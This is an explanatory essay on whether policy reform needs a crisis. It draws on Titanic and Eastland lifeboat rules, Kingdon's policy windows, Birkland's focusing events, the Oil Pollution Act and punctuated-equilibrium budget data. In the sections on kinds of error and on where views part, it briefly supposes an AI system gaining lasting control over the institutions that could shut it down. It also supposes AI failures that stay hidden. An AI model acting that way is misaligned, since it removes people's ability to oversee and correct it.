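# Does reform need a crisis? Policy change, democratic complacency and errors that cannot be undone

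## What it means for reform to depend on a crisis

In crisis-driven reform, governments do little about a known danger until it causes a disaster, and only then change the rules. Political scientists and economists disagree about how common this is and whether anything other than a disaster can prompt the same changes. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers expect that the worst AI failures would leave nobody able to change the rules. Ship safety is a standard example of crisis-driven reform, and official inquiries recorded it in unusual detail.

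### Lifeboats before and after the Titanic

The British liner Titanic sank in the North Atlantic on 15 April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people (Trade Only Today, 2014). The ship had 2,201 people aboard and lifeboat space for 1,178. This complied with the law, which required space for only 962, as calculated by Lord Mersey, who led the official inquiry (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, *Board of Trade's Administration*).

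The Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, had known about the hazard for a generation. In 1886 a committee of its own officers pointed out that a ship with 1,200 people aboard had to carry boats for only 216 of them. The committee recommended doubling the boats and persuading owners to add rafts and collapsible boats until everyone had a place. The next year a House of Commons committee asked for legal compulsion. Parliament passed an Act in 1888, and in 1894 the Board issued a table that set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage. The table's top category was "10,000 and upwards", which made sense when the largest emigrant steamer afloat measured 12,952 tons. Nobody had extended the table by 1912, when the Titanic sailed at 46,328 tons.

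Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, argued that Atlantic travel was the safest in the world and that a ministry should not interfere "as long as the record was a clean one". He also argued that ships were getting stronger, wireless was spreading, extra boats needed extra crew, and many owners already carried more than the law required. Mersey accepted that these arguments had some merit but held that they did not justify the delay.

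The Board was already revising its lifeboat scale when the Titanic sank, which differs somewhat from the usual account that officials did nothing until then. After questions in Parliament, it asked an advisory committee for a new scale in April 1911, and the committee answered in July. One member later told the Commons, in a speech in Hansard (1912), that the committee had recommended a very large increase, but that is true only if one ignores an exemption. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, a ship with efficient watertight compartments and wireless could have sailed under the proposal with boats for 830, fewer than the Titanic carried. The Board's reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, though Mersey was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter some days earlier. The disaster seems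 to have changed the content of the revision rather than prompted it.

By September 1912 the Board had drafted rules that required lifeboats for everyone on board. In January 1914 delegates from 13 countries agreed on the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It required lifeboats and lifejackets for all, an ice patrol, and continuous radio watches on the larger classes of ship, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*.

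### Six steps, and how each one fails

Correction of this sort takes six steps. Someone receives a signal that something is wrong, people with power pay attention, someone diagnoses the cause, an authority decides on a change, others carry it out, and the change persists after people have stopped paying attention.

The signal is weakest where accidents are rare, because an unsafe system can have the same clean record as a safe one until its first serious accident. Chalmers could not distinguish the two using casualty figures alone. A signal can also be spread across several incidents. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe threats that appear as a series of seemingly manageable incidents, each of which officials can deal with without noticing the common cause.

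Policymakers can fail to pay attention to a problem even when the warning is clear, as the reports of 1886 and 1887 show. Boin and colleagues give the example of AIDS in the United States. Politicians avoided mentioning it for years while people died, until the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 led the Reagan administration to treat it as a crisis. The political scientist John Kingdon held that problems usually need a push of this kind. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that statistics and programme evaluations reach officials all the time, but are often not enough by themselves to get a problem onto a crowded agenda.

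It is harder to diagnose what caused a disaster than it looks in hindsight. The Titanic had too few lifeboats, but that was only part of the problem. If more than 1,500 of the 2,201 people aboard died, at most about 700 survived, and several hundred places in the boats must have gone unused. The 1914 convention addressed this too, with crew drills and boats strong enough to lower when full. Inquiries also work under political pressure. The Scholars Strategy Network, summarising work by the disaster researcher Thomas Birkland, warns of a tendency to prefer simple explanations and to shield the powerful, as when commentators blamed Hurricane Katrina's toll on poor residents because they lived below sea level.

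A reform based on a partial diagnosis can do harm. One response to the Titanic disaster was a United States law of March 1915 that required passenger ships to carry more boats and rafts from that November. A shipping executive, A. A. Schantz, had told a Senate committee in December 1913 that the bill would make ships top-heavy and would probably capsize one on the Great Lakes. The Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, had nearly capsized in 1904. Christensen (2015) recounts in *Remembering The Eastland* that her owners acted early and, in July 1915, put three more lifeboats and six rafts, weighing some 10 to 14 tons, on the top deck. An inspector then raised the ship's licensed capacity to 2,570. Three weeks later she rolled over at her dock in Chicago, and 844 people died.

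The lifeboats required by law made the Eastland less stable, but the evidence does not show that the law sank her. She was unstable almost from the start, and no builder, owner or inspector had ever measured her stability after changes to the design. The owners had also laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete on her lower decks that spring. Christensen blames her construction and a decade of alterations. The lawmakers were thinking about how people leave a sinking ship, and had not required anyone to check whether the ship would stay upright with the boats on it.

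Decisions fail when the people making them lack power or agreement. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* records that the Board of Trade apparently had no real authority over how builders divided a hull into compartments, although more compartments would probably have kept the Titanic afloat longer. Reform also faced strong opposition. Six months after the sinking, a member speaking for the owners of nine-tenths of British tonnage attacked the draft rules requiring lifeboats for everyone on board. He argued, in a debate printed in Hansard (1912), that so much weight on the top deck would make many ships unsafe. The objection served the owners' interests, but it was correct for some ships.

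Someone then has to carry out the decision. Only five of the 13 countries ratified the 1914 convention, and IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* notes that the First World War kept it from coming into force. A successor followed in 1929. In Chicago, the Secretary of Commerce asked a district inspector whether the inspector's staff could calculate the stability of ships if the government ordered it, and they could not. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in which identifying a lesson after an incident is fairly easy but changing what people do next time is much harder.

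People forget that a reform also has to last. DeLeo and colleagues describe a cycle, first set out by Anthony Downs in 1972, in which alarm over a problem fades as the costs of fixing it become clear. A measure left unfinished by then may never be finished. A rule can also remain in law but stop working. The 1894 table stayed unchanged for 18 years while ships grew to more than three times the size its drafters had in mind. Governments have since rewritten the convention on safety at sea in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974, and have amended it continually after that.

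### Crisis, reform and kinds of error

Boin and colleagues start with a definition of crisis from earlier work by Uriel Rosenthal. Under this definition, a crisis exists when political and administrative elites perceive a threat to a society's core values or life-sustaining systems that they must address urgently and under deep uncertainty. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the textbook example. Because the definition depends on perception, a crisis can involve no deaths, and even an event that kills a great many people may not qualify. Boin and colleagues also give an objective definition, in which a crisis is a real threat with measurable effects, such as a flood or a cyberattack, regardless of how people perceive it.

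Khemani (2017), in a World Bank working paper, defines reform as a change in government policies or institutional rules, made because the existing ones are not working well. By this definition, requiring lifeboat places for everyone aboard instead of setting the number by a ship's tonnage is a reform, but emergency spending usually is not. DeLeo and colleagues found that the laws the United States Congress passed in the early months of COVID-19 paid for relief, testing and care, but did not change existing institutions to prevent another pandemic. They add that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many such laws merely send more money to existing programmes.

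Slow-onset harm is damage that builds gradually, with no single moment that counts as the event. Antibiotic resistance, for example, has built up over many years as doctors overprescribed and bacteria adapted. Boin and colleagues call this kind of harm a creeping crisis and see one consolation in the time it gives authorities to act. However, authorities will not use that time if they do not know it is short.

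A recoverable error leaves in place the people and institutions able to notice and correct it, with the power to do so. An unrecoverable error destroys or permanently disables them. The same error can be unrecoverable for some people and recoverable for others. The Titanic's shortage of lifeboats was unrecoverable for most of the people aboard, but recoverable for the Board of Trade, Parliament and the shipping lines, which all still existed the day after the sinking. No surviving modern society has made an error that was unrecoverable for the society as a whole, so examples at that level are hypothetical, such as a war that leaves no functioning governments or an AI system that gains lasting control over the institutions that could have shut it down.

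An error can be slow and unrecoverable at once, if the damage passes a point of no return before anyone treats it as urgent.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only helpful

People who say that reform needs a crisis may mean that crises are necessary for reform, that they are sufficient for it, or only that they make it more likely. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not count against the others.

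If reform requires a crisis, no government reforms without one, so a single clear counterexample would refute the claim. The lifeboat rules are a possible counterexample. The committee of 1886 remarked that the emigrant trade had run for some years with very little loss of life, yet the rules that followed raised the requirement for a large emigrant ship from 216 places to 962. But by the shipowners' own figures, British merchant shipping as a whole was losing about 2,000 lives a year in the early 1890s, and Parliament may have had those deaths in mind. The newsletter *Reform Windows Are Made, Not Found* names two economic cases: Australia, which floated its dollar in 1983 and then cut tariffs, and Colombia, which opened its trade and financial markets in 1990 without being forced to by a collapse. Someone who thinks crises are necessary could answer that Australia had only just come through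 a recession.

If a crisis is whatever elites perceive as urgent, the claim that reform needs a crisis is nearly true by definition, because elites seldom reform what they do not think urgent. The claim can be tested only if an outsider can identify the crisis without looking at the response, for instance by counting deaths or measuring the fall in output.

Sufficiency means that a crisis reliably brings reform. Crises that no reform followed count against this, and they are easy to find. DeLeo and colleagues cite school shootings in the United States, which draw intense attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival camps fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. They conclude more generally that "change is never guaranteed". A defender of sufficiency can reply that the crisis was not bad enough, but an honest defender has to define "bad enough" before checking whether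 reform followed.

The claim that crises make reform more likely is the most modest and the hardest to test, because no single case can refute it. Testing it requires comparing how often reform follows a crisis with how often it occurs in similar places without one. Famous disasters are a poor sample, since many are famous because of the reforms that followed. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) makes this kind of comparison for economic policy. It finds that countries with extremely high inflation, or an extreme gap between official and black-market exchange rates, later performed better than countries where the same problems were only moderately bad. It finds no such pattern for trade deficits, budget deficits or shrinking economies. The test uses later performance as a proxy for reform. Even so, the mixed results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that "crisis"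 is a single cause with a single effect.

### Where the main views part

The positions in this debate can be put briefly.

- Students of disaster policy, Kingdon and Birkland among them, hold that sudden visible harm opens a short window in which reform can pass.
- Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones hold that policy stands still for long periods and then changes abruptly, with disasters as only one of several possible triggers.
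- Some economists hold that a crisis ends a deadlock over who will pay for reform by making further delay too expensive.
- The political theorist David Runciman holds that democracies which keep surviving crises come to expect survival, and so grow slower to avoid the next one.
- Defenders of foresight hold that governments can and sometimes do make rules before any disaster, or can learn from simulated ones.
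- On AI, one camp holds that some errors would leave no chance to recover, and another that smaller failures will give usable warning first.

They disagree on three points. One is whether disasters produce reforms that fit the danger. Requiring lifeboats for everyone aboard was a reasonable response to the Titanic but dangerous for the Eastland, a difference that would be lost if every new law were counted as a success.

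They also disagree about whether survival breeds complacency. Chalmers's clean record shows officials relaxing when nothing has gone wrong, so it is not quite evidence for Runciman, whose claim concerns societies that have survived a crisis. Closer evidence comes from October 1912, six months after the Titanic sank, when the shipowners' spokesman cited the fall in annual deaths at sea from 2,000 to 700 as proof that the industry did best when the government left it alone.

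The last disagreement is over whether AI failures will be visible and survivable. The loss of the Titanic was both, because the public learned of it almost at once and every institution that had to respond was intact. If an AI failure is hidden or gradual, correction might never get past the first two steps. An unrecoverable failure would remove the people who have to take the remaining four steps, however clear the signal had been. Those who expect usable warnings generally don't deny this, but they expect smaller failures of the same kind to come first and to be clear enough that somebody acts on them.

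## Sudden visible harm opens a window for reform

Governments face more problems than they have attention or money for, and Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, asks why only some reach the agenda. Most policy scholars still start from the answer John Kingdon gave in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health care and transport policy in Washington. He argued that problems, solutions and political support develop largely separately, and that policy changes when they happen to meet. A disaster can bring them together.

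### Three streams and a window

Kingdon called these three strands streams, and Cairney and Jones (2016) describe them in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*. The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists inside and outside government circulate, criticise and recombine for years until the proposals look workable and acceptable. The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and who holds office.

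A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) compares it to a space launch that controllers will abort unless every condition is right. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

The solution has to exist before the event because officials can attend to only a tiny share of their responsibilities and soon turn to something else. A proposal for major change, however, can take decades to become technically sound and acceptable to the people who would have to support it. By the time a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". The idea of a lifeboat place for everyone aboard, for example, was already 26 years old when the Titanic sank. Officials also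 tend not to dwell on problems that nobody knows how to solve, so without a proposal their attention may not last.

Policy entrepreneurs have an important role in this process. Kingdon used the term for people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes a passage in which they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Kingdon thought they depended heavily on circumstances, like surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney adds that later studies found them more influential in smaller political systems than in the federal government Kingdon studied.

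The reform that passes after a disaster is therefore the one that was ready, which may not suit the problem. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the clearest example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly enacted the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal justice and intelligence measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after they happened, so its 2004 report could not have informed the Act.

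DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022. They acknowledge the common criticism that its users use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. This is a weakness because someone who already knows that a law passed can usually find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood to explain it.

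### What counts as a focusing event

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland (1997) tried to make one part of the framework precise enough to test. He examined "potential focusing events", which he defined by five conditions.

- The event is sudden. This excludes droughts, recessions and diseases that build up over months, however many people they harm. Some rival theories do count a recession as a shock.
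- It is relatively rare. Everyday harms such as road deaths don't qualify, and Birkland later suggested that disasters which become frequent may stop focusing attention too.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm to come. Elections, court rulings and scientific breakthroughs are therefore out. A near miss can be in, because possible harm is enough.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or a community of interest. This excludes harm spread thinly over a whole population.
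- The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. This excludes anything that officials or companies know about well before everyone else, which would give them time to prepare their account of it or to keep the matter among specialists.

Birkland used the word "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will attract. He accepts that the theory explains events only after the fact. But the definition leaves out the government's response, so a disaster that meets all five conditions and changes nothing still counts as evidence.

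### Why some disasters found advocates

Birkland applied the definition to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He recorded each event's size, using measures such as deaths and property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then looked at how much discussion of the subject grew, assuming that an event's effects show up within about two years. He also compared who testified to congressional committees before and after an event.

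Different kinds of disaster produced different politics, most clearly in the cases of oil and nuclear power. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups and the oil industry both understood the political value of the pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals. Environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez.

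Unlike the Exxon Valdez spill, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage. By all accounts it killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much more willing to testify about the accident than the oil industry was after the spill, and its representatives argued that the plant's backup systems had worked. Critics and defenders of nuclear power were both already well organised, and both could use the accident to support their case. Birkland also disputes the popular belief that Three Mile Island caused the collapse of the American nuclear industry. He cites Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting nuclear power had already broken up by 1974.

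So an event seems to need advocates who can explain what it means and offer a remedy. Kingdon similarly wrote that focusing events need an accompaniment, such as an existing worry or another event close in time. Opponents of reform have an easier task because they can often win by waiting, as delay shifts the debate from alarm at the event to the drawbacks of acting. Birkland describes how the National Rifle Association and its allies respond to school shootings by condemning hasty decisions and the use of tragedy for political gain.

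### The Exxon Valdez and a bill fourteen years old

The Exxon Valdez spill is the standard success story for this view, though Congress had been working on the relevant bill since 1975. The bill's sponsor, Representative Walter B. Jones, chaired the House committee responsible for merchant shipping. A few months after the spill, he wrote an exasperated history of the bill in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989).

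The bill would have made spillers liable for damage and set up a fund, paid for by the oil industry, to compensate victims when the spiller's liability ran out. Jones's committee approved a version in every Congress from 1975 onwards, and the full House passed a version in five of those Congresses. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. The House generally wanted it to, but the bill the Senate passed in 1986 left state law alone.

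Large spills kept happening during those years. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground 27 miles off Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed the oil spill bill the following September by 322 votes to 59, but the Senate did not pass its version until ten days before the session ended in October 1978, too late to reconcile the two. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and in 1979 a well in the Bay of Campeche began a leak that lasted nine months and released at least 125 million gallons. In 1980 the oil provisions nearly became law as part of a bill on hazardous waste, but Congress was more worried about toxic dumps such as Love Canal, and negotiators dropped the oil provisions to get the rest passed. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil spill bill until 1984.

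Jones reintroduced the bill on 16 March 1989. Eight days later the Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil, the largest spill in American waters up to then, according to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. The spill met all of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and rare in scale, the harm was obvious and concentrated on one stretch of Alaskan coast, and voters and legislators saw it on television at the same time.

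Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act took almost 17 months to become law. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House in November, but Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported in June 1990 that the committee reconciling them had achieved little. Crow thought recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push lawmakers to act. NOAA lists ten more spills between the Exxon Valdez and the signing of the Act, three of them within about a day in June 1989. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit those three, along with the Exxon Valdez, for the unanimous final votes in both chambers. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 18 August 1990.

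The Act raised the limit on a ship's liability for clean-up. The earlier general limit was $150 per gross ton. For large tankers, the new limit was $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever was greater, according to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. The spill also widened the bill, which for most of its history had dealt with who pays after an accident. In the summer of 1989, House leaders decided to add measures on prevention and response. In the older dispute over states' liability laws, Congress left those laws in force, which Jones had opposed.

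It is hard to believe that the bill would have won every vote in the Senate without the spill, since the House had already passed it five times without it becoming law. Some of the groundwork was in place, however. The administration had dropped its opposition, and a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance the fund had been in law since 1986, though it would take effect only if Congress passed the rest of the legislation by a deadline, by then the end of 1990. The size of the spill does not explain the result, since the Argo Merchant's was nearly as large. Birkland emphasizes the setting, an apparently untouched wilderness, and the newer technology that let broadcasters show it live. That is plausible, but we cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the changed politics, or of the ten spills that followed, from a single case.

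### Later revisions

Birkland has since revised both Kingdon's idea and his own. Kingdon had counted three things as focusing events: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland argues that only a crisis or disaster is an event, because only it happens at a particular time and place. In his view, advocates work on symbols constantly, and personal experience is better understood as a motive. He proposes reserving the term for sudden, harmful and unexpected events.

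The change to his own theory matters more for reform. He had assumed that a disaster narrows the debate by clarifying what went wrong, but he now thinks it often widens the debate at first. The hijackers of 2001 carried simple weapons through airport screening and got through unlocked cockpit doors, yet the attacks revived almost every aviation security proposal of the previous decades. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because it had the power to legislate on them. On this view, the range of proposals later shrinks, and what survives depends on what the institution can do as well as on what caused the harm.

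COVID-19 dominated politics without fitting the definition. DeLeo and colleagues found that it met Birkland's conditions of being harmful and relatively rare but failed the rest, because it took weeks to reach the United States, it was global, and health officials knew of it before the public did. They then counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record, the log of what members say in Congress, from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on mentions, although they had only nine months of data on it. But the number of mentions did not depend simply on how many people were ill. They estimated that about eight extra human cases of bird flu went with 32% more mentions, and some 1.7 million COVID-19 cases with almost 70% more. Congress was presumably reacting to what bird flu might become.

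They conclude that events and statistics are two ends of a scale. When cases multiply fast enough, the public and officials start treating the numbers as a single event, and milestones such as the 100,000th death draw more notice than the daily count. They sort cases by how quickly the signs of harm accumulate and how long the harm lasts.

| Signs of harm accumulate | Harm lasts | Example | Likely response |
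|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Weeks to a couple of months | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention in the United States |
| Gradually | Many months or years | Bird flu | Preparation before the worst happens |
| Rapidly | Weeks to a couple of months | SARS, most natural disasters | Intense attention that soon fades, with modest changes |
| Rapidly | Many months or years | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, used mainly for relief |

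Bird flu is the encouraging case in this table because American policymakers reorganised parts of their emergency planning and revised vaccine liability rules even though the virus never began to spread easily between people.

A more recent worry is that disasters are losing their power to hold attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower for the storms during and after the pandemic. The article argues that political polarisation and the pandemic's flood of information and misinformation have weakened the stories advocates use to give a disaster meaning. The decline in searches may be real, but it is far from enough to establish that explanation. Each group has only six hurricanes, no two storms do the same damage, and people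 may have changed where they look for news. Searches also measure public curiosity, and a bill can advance without much of that. Researchers evidently still disagree about what counts as a focusing event, since the article calls the pandemic a massive one, which DeLeo and colleagues had denied five years earlier.

### Slow, scattered and hidden harm

These conditions imply that governments will neglect some harms for reasons unrelated to how large the harms are. Slow harm has to reach the agenda through statistics, which Kingdon thought were often too weak on their own. The model therefore predicts that governments will neglect slow harm for a long time, then act when a sudden event comes to represent the whole problem. Bird flu suggests an exception when officials already fear a specific catastrophe and are watching the numbers for signs of it.

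Scattered harm should attract less reform per death than concentrated harm. In Kingdon's example, flying is safer than driving, but an air crash kills many people in one place at once, so aviation is much more prone to focusing events.

Hidden harm does not meet the last condition, and perhaps several others. If a company or ministry learns of a failure first, as when only the developer notices an AI failure, it can choose when and how to disclose it. By the time it does, the danger may seem to have passed. Three Mile Island suggests that even a public accident creates less pressure for reform when its damage is invisible, because each side can then give its own account of how serious it was. Reform will therefore probably follow the exposure of a hidden harm, perhaps long after the harm began.

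Tobacco control is hard to explain with the narrow version of the theory. Smoking kills slowly and its victims are spread across the whole population, yet many governments came to restrict it. Cairney describes how campaigners combined the medical evidence with appeals about children's health, estimated the economic costs, and called smoking an epidemic. Kingdon's broader framework can explain this because it allows a symbol or a skilled entrepreneur to help open a window for reform, as a disaster can. Under Birkland's more precise definition, tobacco had no focusing event, so anyone who uses that definition has to accept that some large reforms happened without one.

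## Why policy stands still for years and then changes abruptly

Governments have also made large reforms without a focusing event on subjects other than tobacco. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe a pattern called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. In their theory, a disaster can trigger the large change, but so can a new way of describing a problem, a change of government, or a backlog that has grown too large to ignore.

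*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) gives the example of American public pensions. In 1939 Congress made major amendments to Social Security, then a small pension programme. Over the next eleven years two presidents asked for more, advisory commissions recommended reform, and committees held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then, in August 1950, President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage. Spending on the programme had grown by 3% the year before, and it now grew by 25% and then 37%. No pension disaster preceded the law, and the case for expansion had been good all along, since new members would have paid in for years before drawing anything out.

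### Scarce attention and costly decisions

Baumgartner and Jones argued against incrementalism, the view that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. This view can be written as P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t), where P is the policy, such as a budget, and e is a small random adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many independent influences, the yearly changes should form a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most changes moderate and almost none extreme. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, report that real budget changes never follow this pattern.

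Jones and Baumgartner's explanation starts with attention. Officials in Washington have more information than they can use, because interest groups, think tanks and government agencies all have reasons to supply it. They watch a few indicators of a problem and disregard the rest until something makes that impossible, and then they have a lot of catching up to do. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. An ideal official would instead combine every indicator, weight each by its reliability and relevance, and adjust policy a little whenever the total moved. For example, policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq before the photographs of prisoner abuse came out, but they treated it as irrelevant.

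The way governments divide up their work makes this worse. On most subjects, a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups makes the decisions and shares a favourable account of what the policy is for. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. As long as outsiders accept the account, the group makes small adjustments and few others get involved. If critics persuade people to see the subject differently, new committees and campaigners take an interest, their involvement attracts others, and policy can change very fast. The closed group that once promoted American nuclear power was a policy monopoly.

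Even officials who are paying attention have to get a decision through. Institutional friction is the difficulty that rules, veto points and limited attention add to turning new information into a change of policy. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen list four sources of it: noticing that a decision is needed, finding the relevant information, getting the necessary people to agree, and carrying out the agreement. In the United States, reaching agreement is usually much harder than carrying it out. It also gets harder as a proposal advances, since a committee chair can schedule a hearing fairly easily but a law needs both chambers and the president. The oil spill bill that passed the House five times without becoming law ran into this kind of friction.

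### A worked example

Suppose a safety agency needs its budget to rise by $1 million, $2 million or $3 million each year. A legislature without friction would grant each increase as it arose, while one with friction would do nothing until the shortfall reached $10 million and then make up the whole shortfall at once. The table shows twelve years of this example, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Change without a threshold | Shortfall built up | Change with a threshold |
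|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agency's needs grow by $24 million in total. The first legislature provides all of it in twelve small steps. The second provides $22 million in two large steps, leaving $2 million unfunded at the end, and makes no moderate changes. Real budgets tend to show small changes where this table has zeros, because of inflation and routine adjustments, but the overall pattern is similar.

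The budget jumps in years when nothing unusual happens. Needs rise by $3 million in year 5, but they rise by the same amount in years 2 and 8, when the legislature does nothing. The rise in year 11 is exactly average. A historian who looked for the cause of the second reform among the events of year 11 would probably pick one of them and be wrong. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about earthquakes, in which friction holds two plates together while pressure builds. The plates slip violently because of the stored pressure, and no sudden increase in force is needed.

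Suppose an accident makes the shortfall in the example seem $5 million larger than it is. In year 1, the apparent shortfall would be $7 million, and the legislature would still do nothing. In year 3, it would be $11 million, and the legislature would pass reform two years early. So the same accident can trigger reform or have no effect, depending on how much pressure has already built up.

Real thresholds also change over time. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a problem gets attention more easily when officials are already dealing with a related one, and less easily when they are busy with a war or an economic crisis. A crisis in one field can therefore delay reform in another.

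### Kurtosis and the American evidence

Researchers cannot observe a government's threshold directly, so they look at the distribution of policy changes. They usually summarise it with kurtosis, which is high when many values are close to the average and a few are very far from it. They calculate it by raising each value's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results, and dividing by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, a value ten times as far from the average counts 10,000 times as much. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

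In the worked example, kurtosis is 2 without a threshold and 4.2 with one. If the threshold were $20 million, there would be one change of $20 million in the twelve years and no change in the other eleven, and kurtosis would be about 10. The agency's needs are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from friction.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen looked for this effect in 15 sets of American data with more than 300,000 observations. They ranked the institutions in advance by how much friction each should impose. Stock markets and elections ranked lowest because they simply add up the choices of investors and voters. News coverage came next, followed by congressional hearings, presidential orders and laws, with budgets at the top. For most of the political series, they counted items on each subject, such as laws about health or defence, and calculated the yearly percentage change.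 A jump in the figures for laws therefore means that Congress passed more laws on a subject, whether or not policy changed much. Budget figures are closer to what the theory is about.

All 12 series with reported kurtosis had values above 3. The average was about 6 for markets, elections and news, 23 for hearings, orders, laws and specialist coverage of Congress, and 72 for budgets. This is roughly the predicted order, but presidential orders scored lower than newspaper stories, and laws scored lower than hearings. A second test, which estimated how slowly large increases become rarer as their size grows, put laws above hearings and hearings above news.

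A handful of extreme values can determine kurtosis, which is a serious weakness, so Jones, Sulkin and Larsen left out changes of more than 1,000%. Baumgartner and colleagues prefer L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to outliers and is about 0.123 for a normal distribution. They applied it to 32 series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. The American series overlap heavily with the earlier ones, so the two measures can be compared.

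| American series, from least to most expected friction | Kurtosis, Jones and colleagues | L-kurtosis, Baumgartner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential elections | 5.85 | 0.25 |
| Senate elections | 4.52 | 0.22 |
| House elections | 3.67 | 0.30 |
| New York Times stories | 10.18 | 0.28 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 | 0.27 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 0.33 |
| Presidential orders | 9.75 | 0.25 |
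| Laws | 23.81 | 0.25 |
| Total federal spending | 59.55 | 0.54 |
| Spending authority by programme | 85.29 | 0.48 |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that punctuation increases with friction in all three countries. For the United States, the L-kurtosis figures support only part of this. Budgets stand out, at about 0.5. But elections and news average 0.26, and so do the seven series between them and the budgets, which include bills and specialist coverage as well as those in the table. Laws need the agreement of two chambers and a president, while a presidential order needs one signature, yet both score 0.25. There is strong evidence that budgets change in bursts, but the evidence that each added layer of friction makes the bursts more extreme is much weaker than the original averages suggest.

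### Budgets in seven countries, and a disputed law

Outside the United States, the pattern has also held up best in budgets. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) covers the national budgets of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark, along with some state and local budgets. Both presidential and parliamentary systems had many tiny budget changes and occasional huge ones. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. L-kurtosis ranged from about 0.3 in Britain, where a majority government faces few obstacles, to about 0.6 in Belgium, where it faces many. That fits the friction theory, but seven countries are too few to exclude other explanations.

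In most of these systems, increases were more punctuated than cuts. Governments seem to rush into a new field but withdraw slowly, because agencies, budgets and beneficiaries have grown up around the policy. A hurried reform may therefore be hard to undo even if it turns out to be poor.

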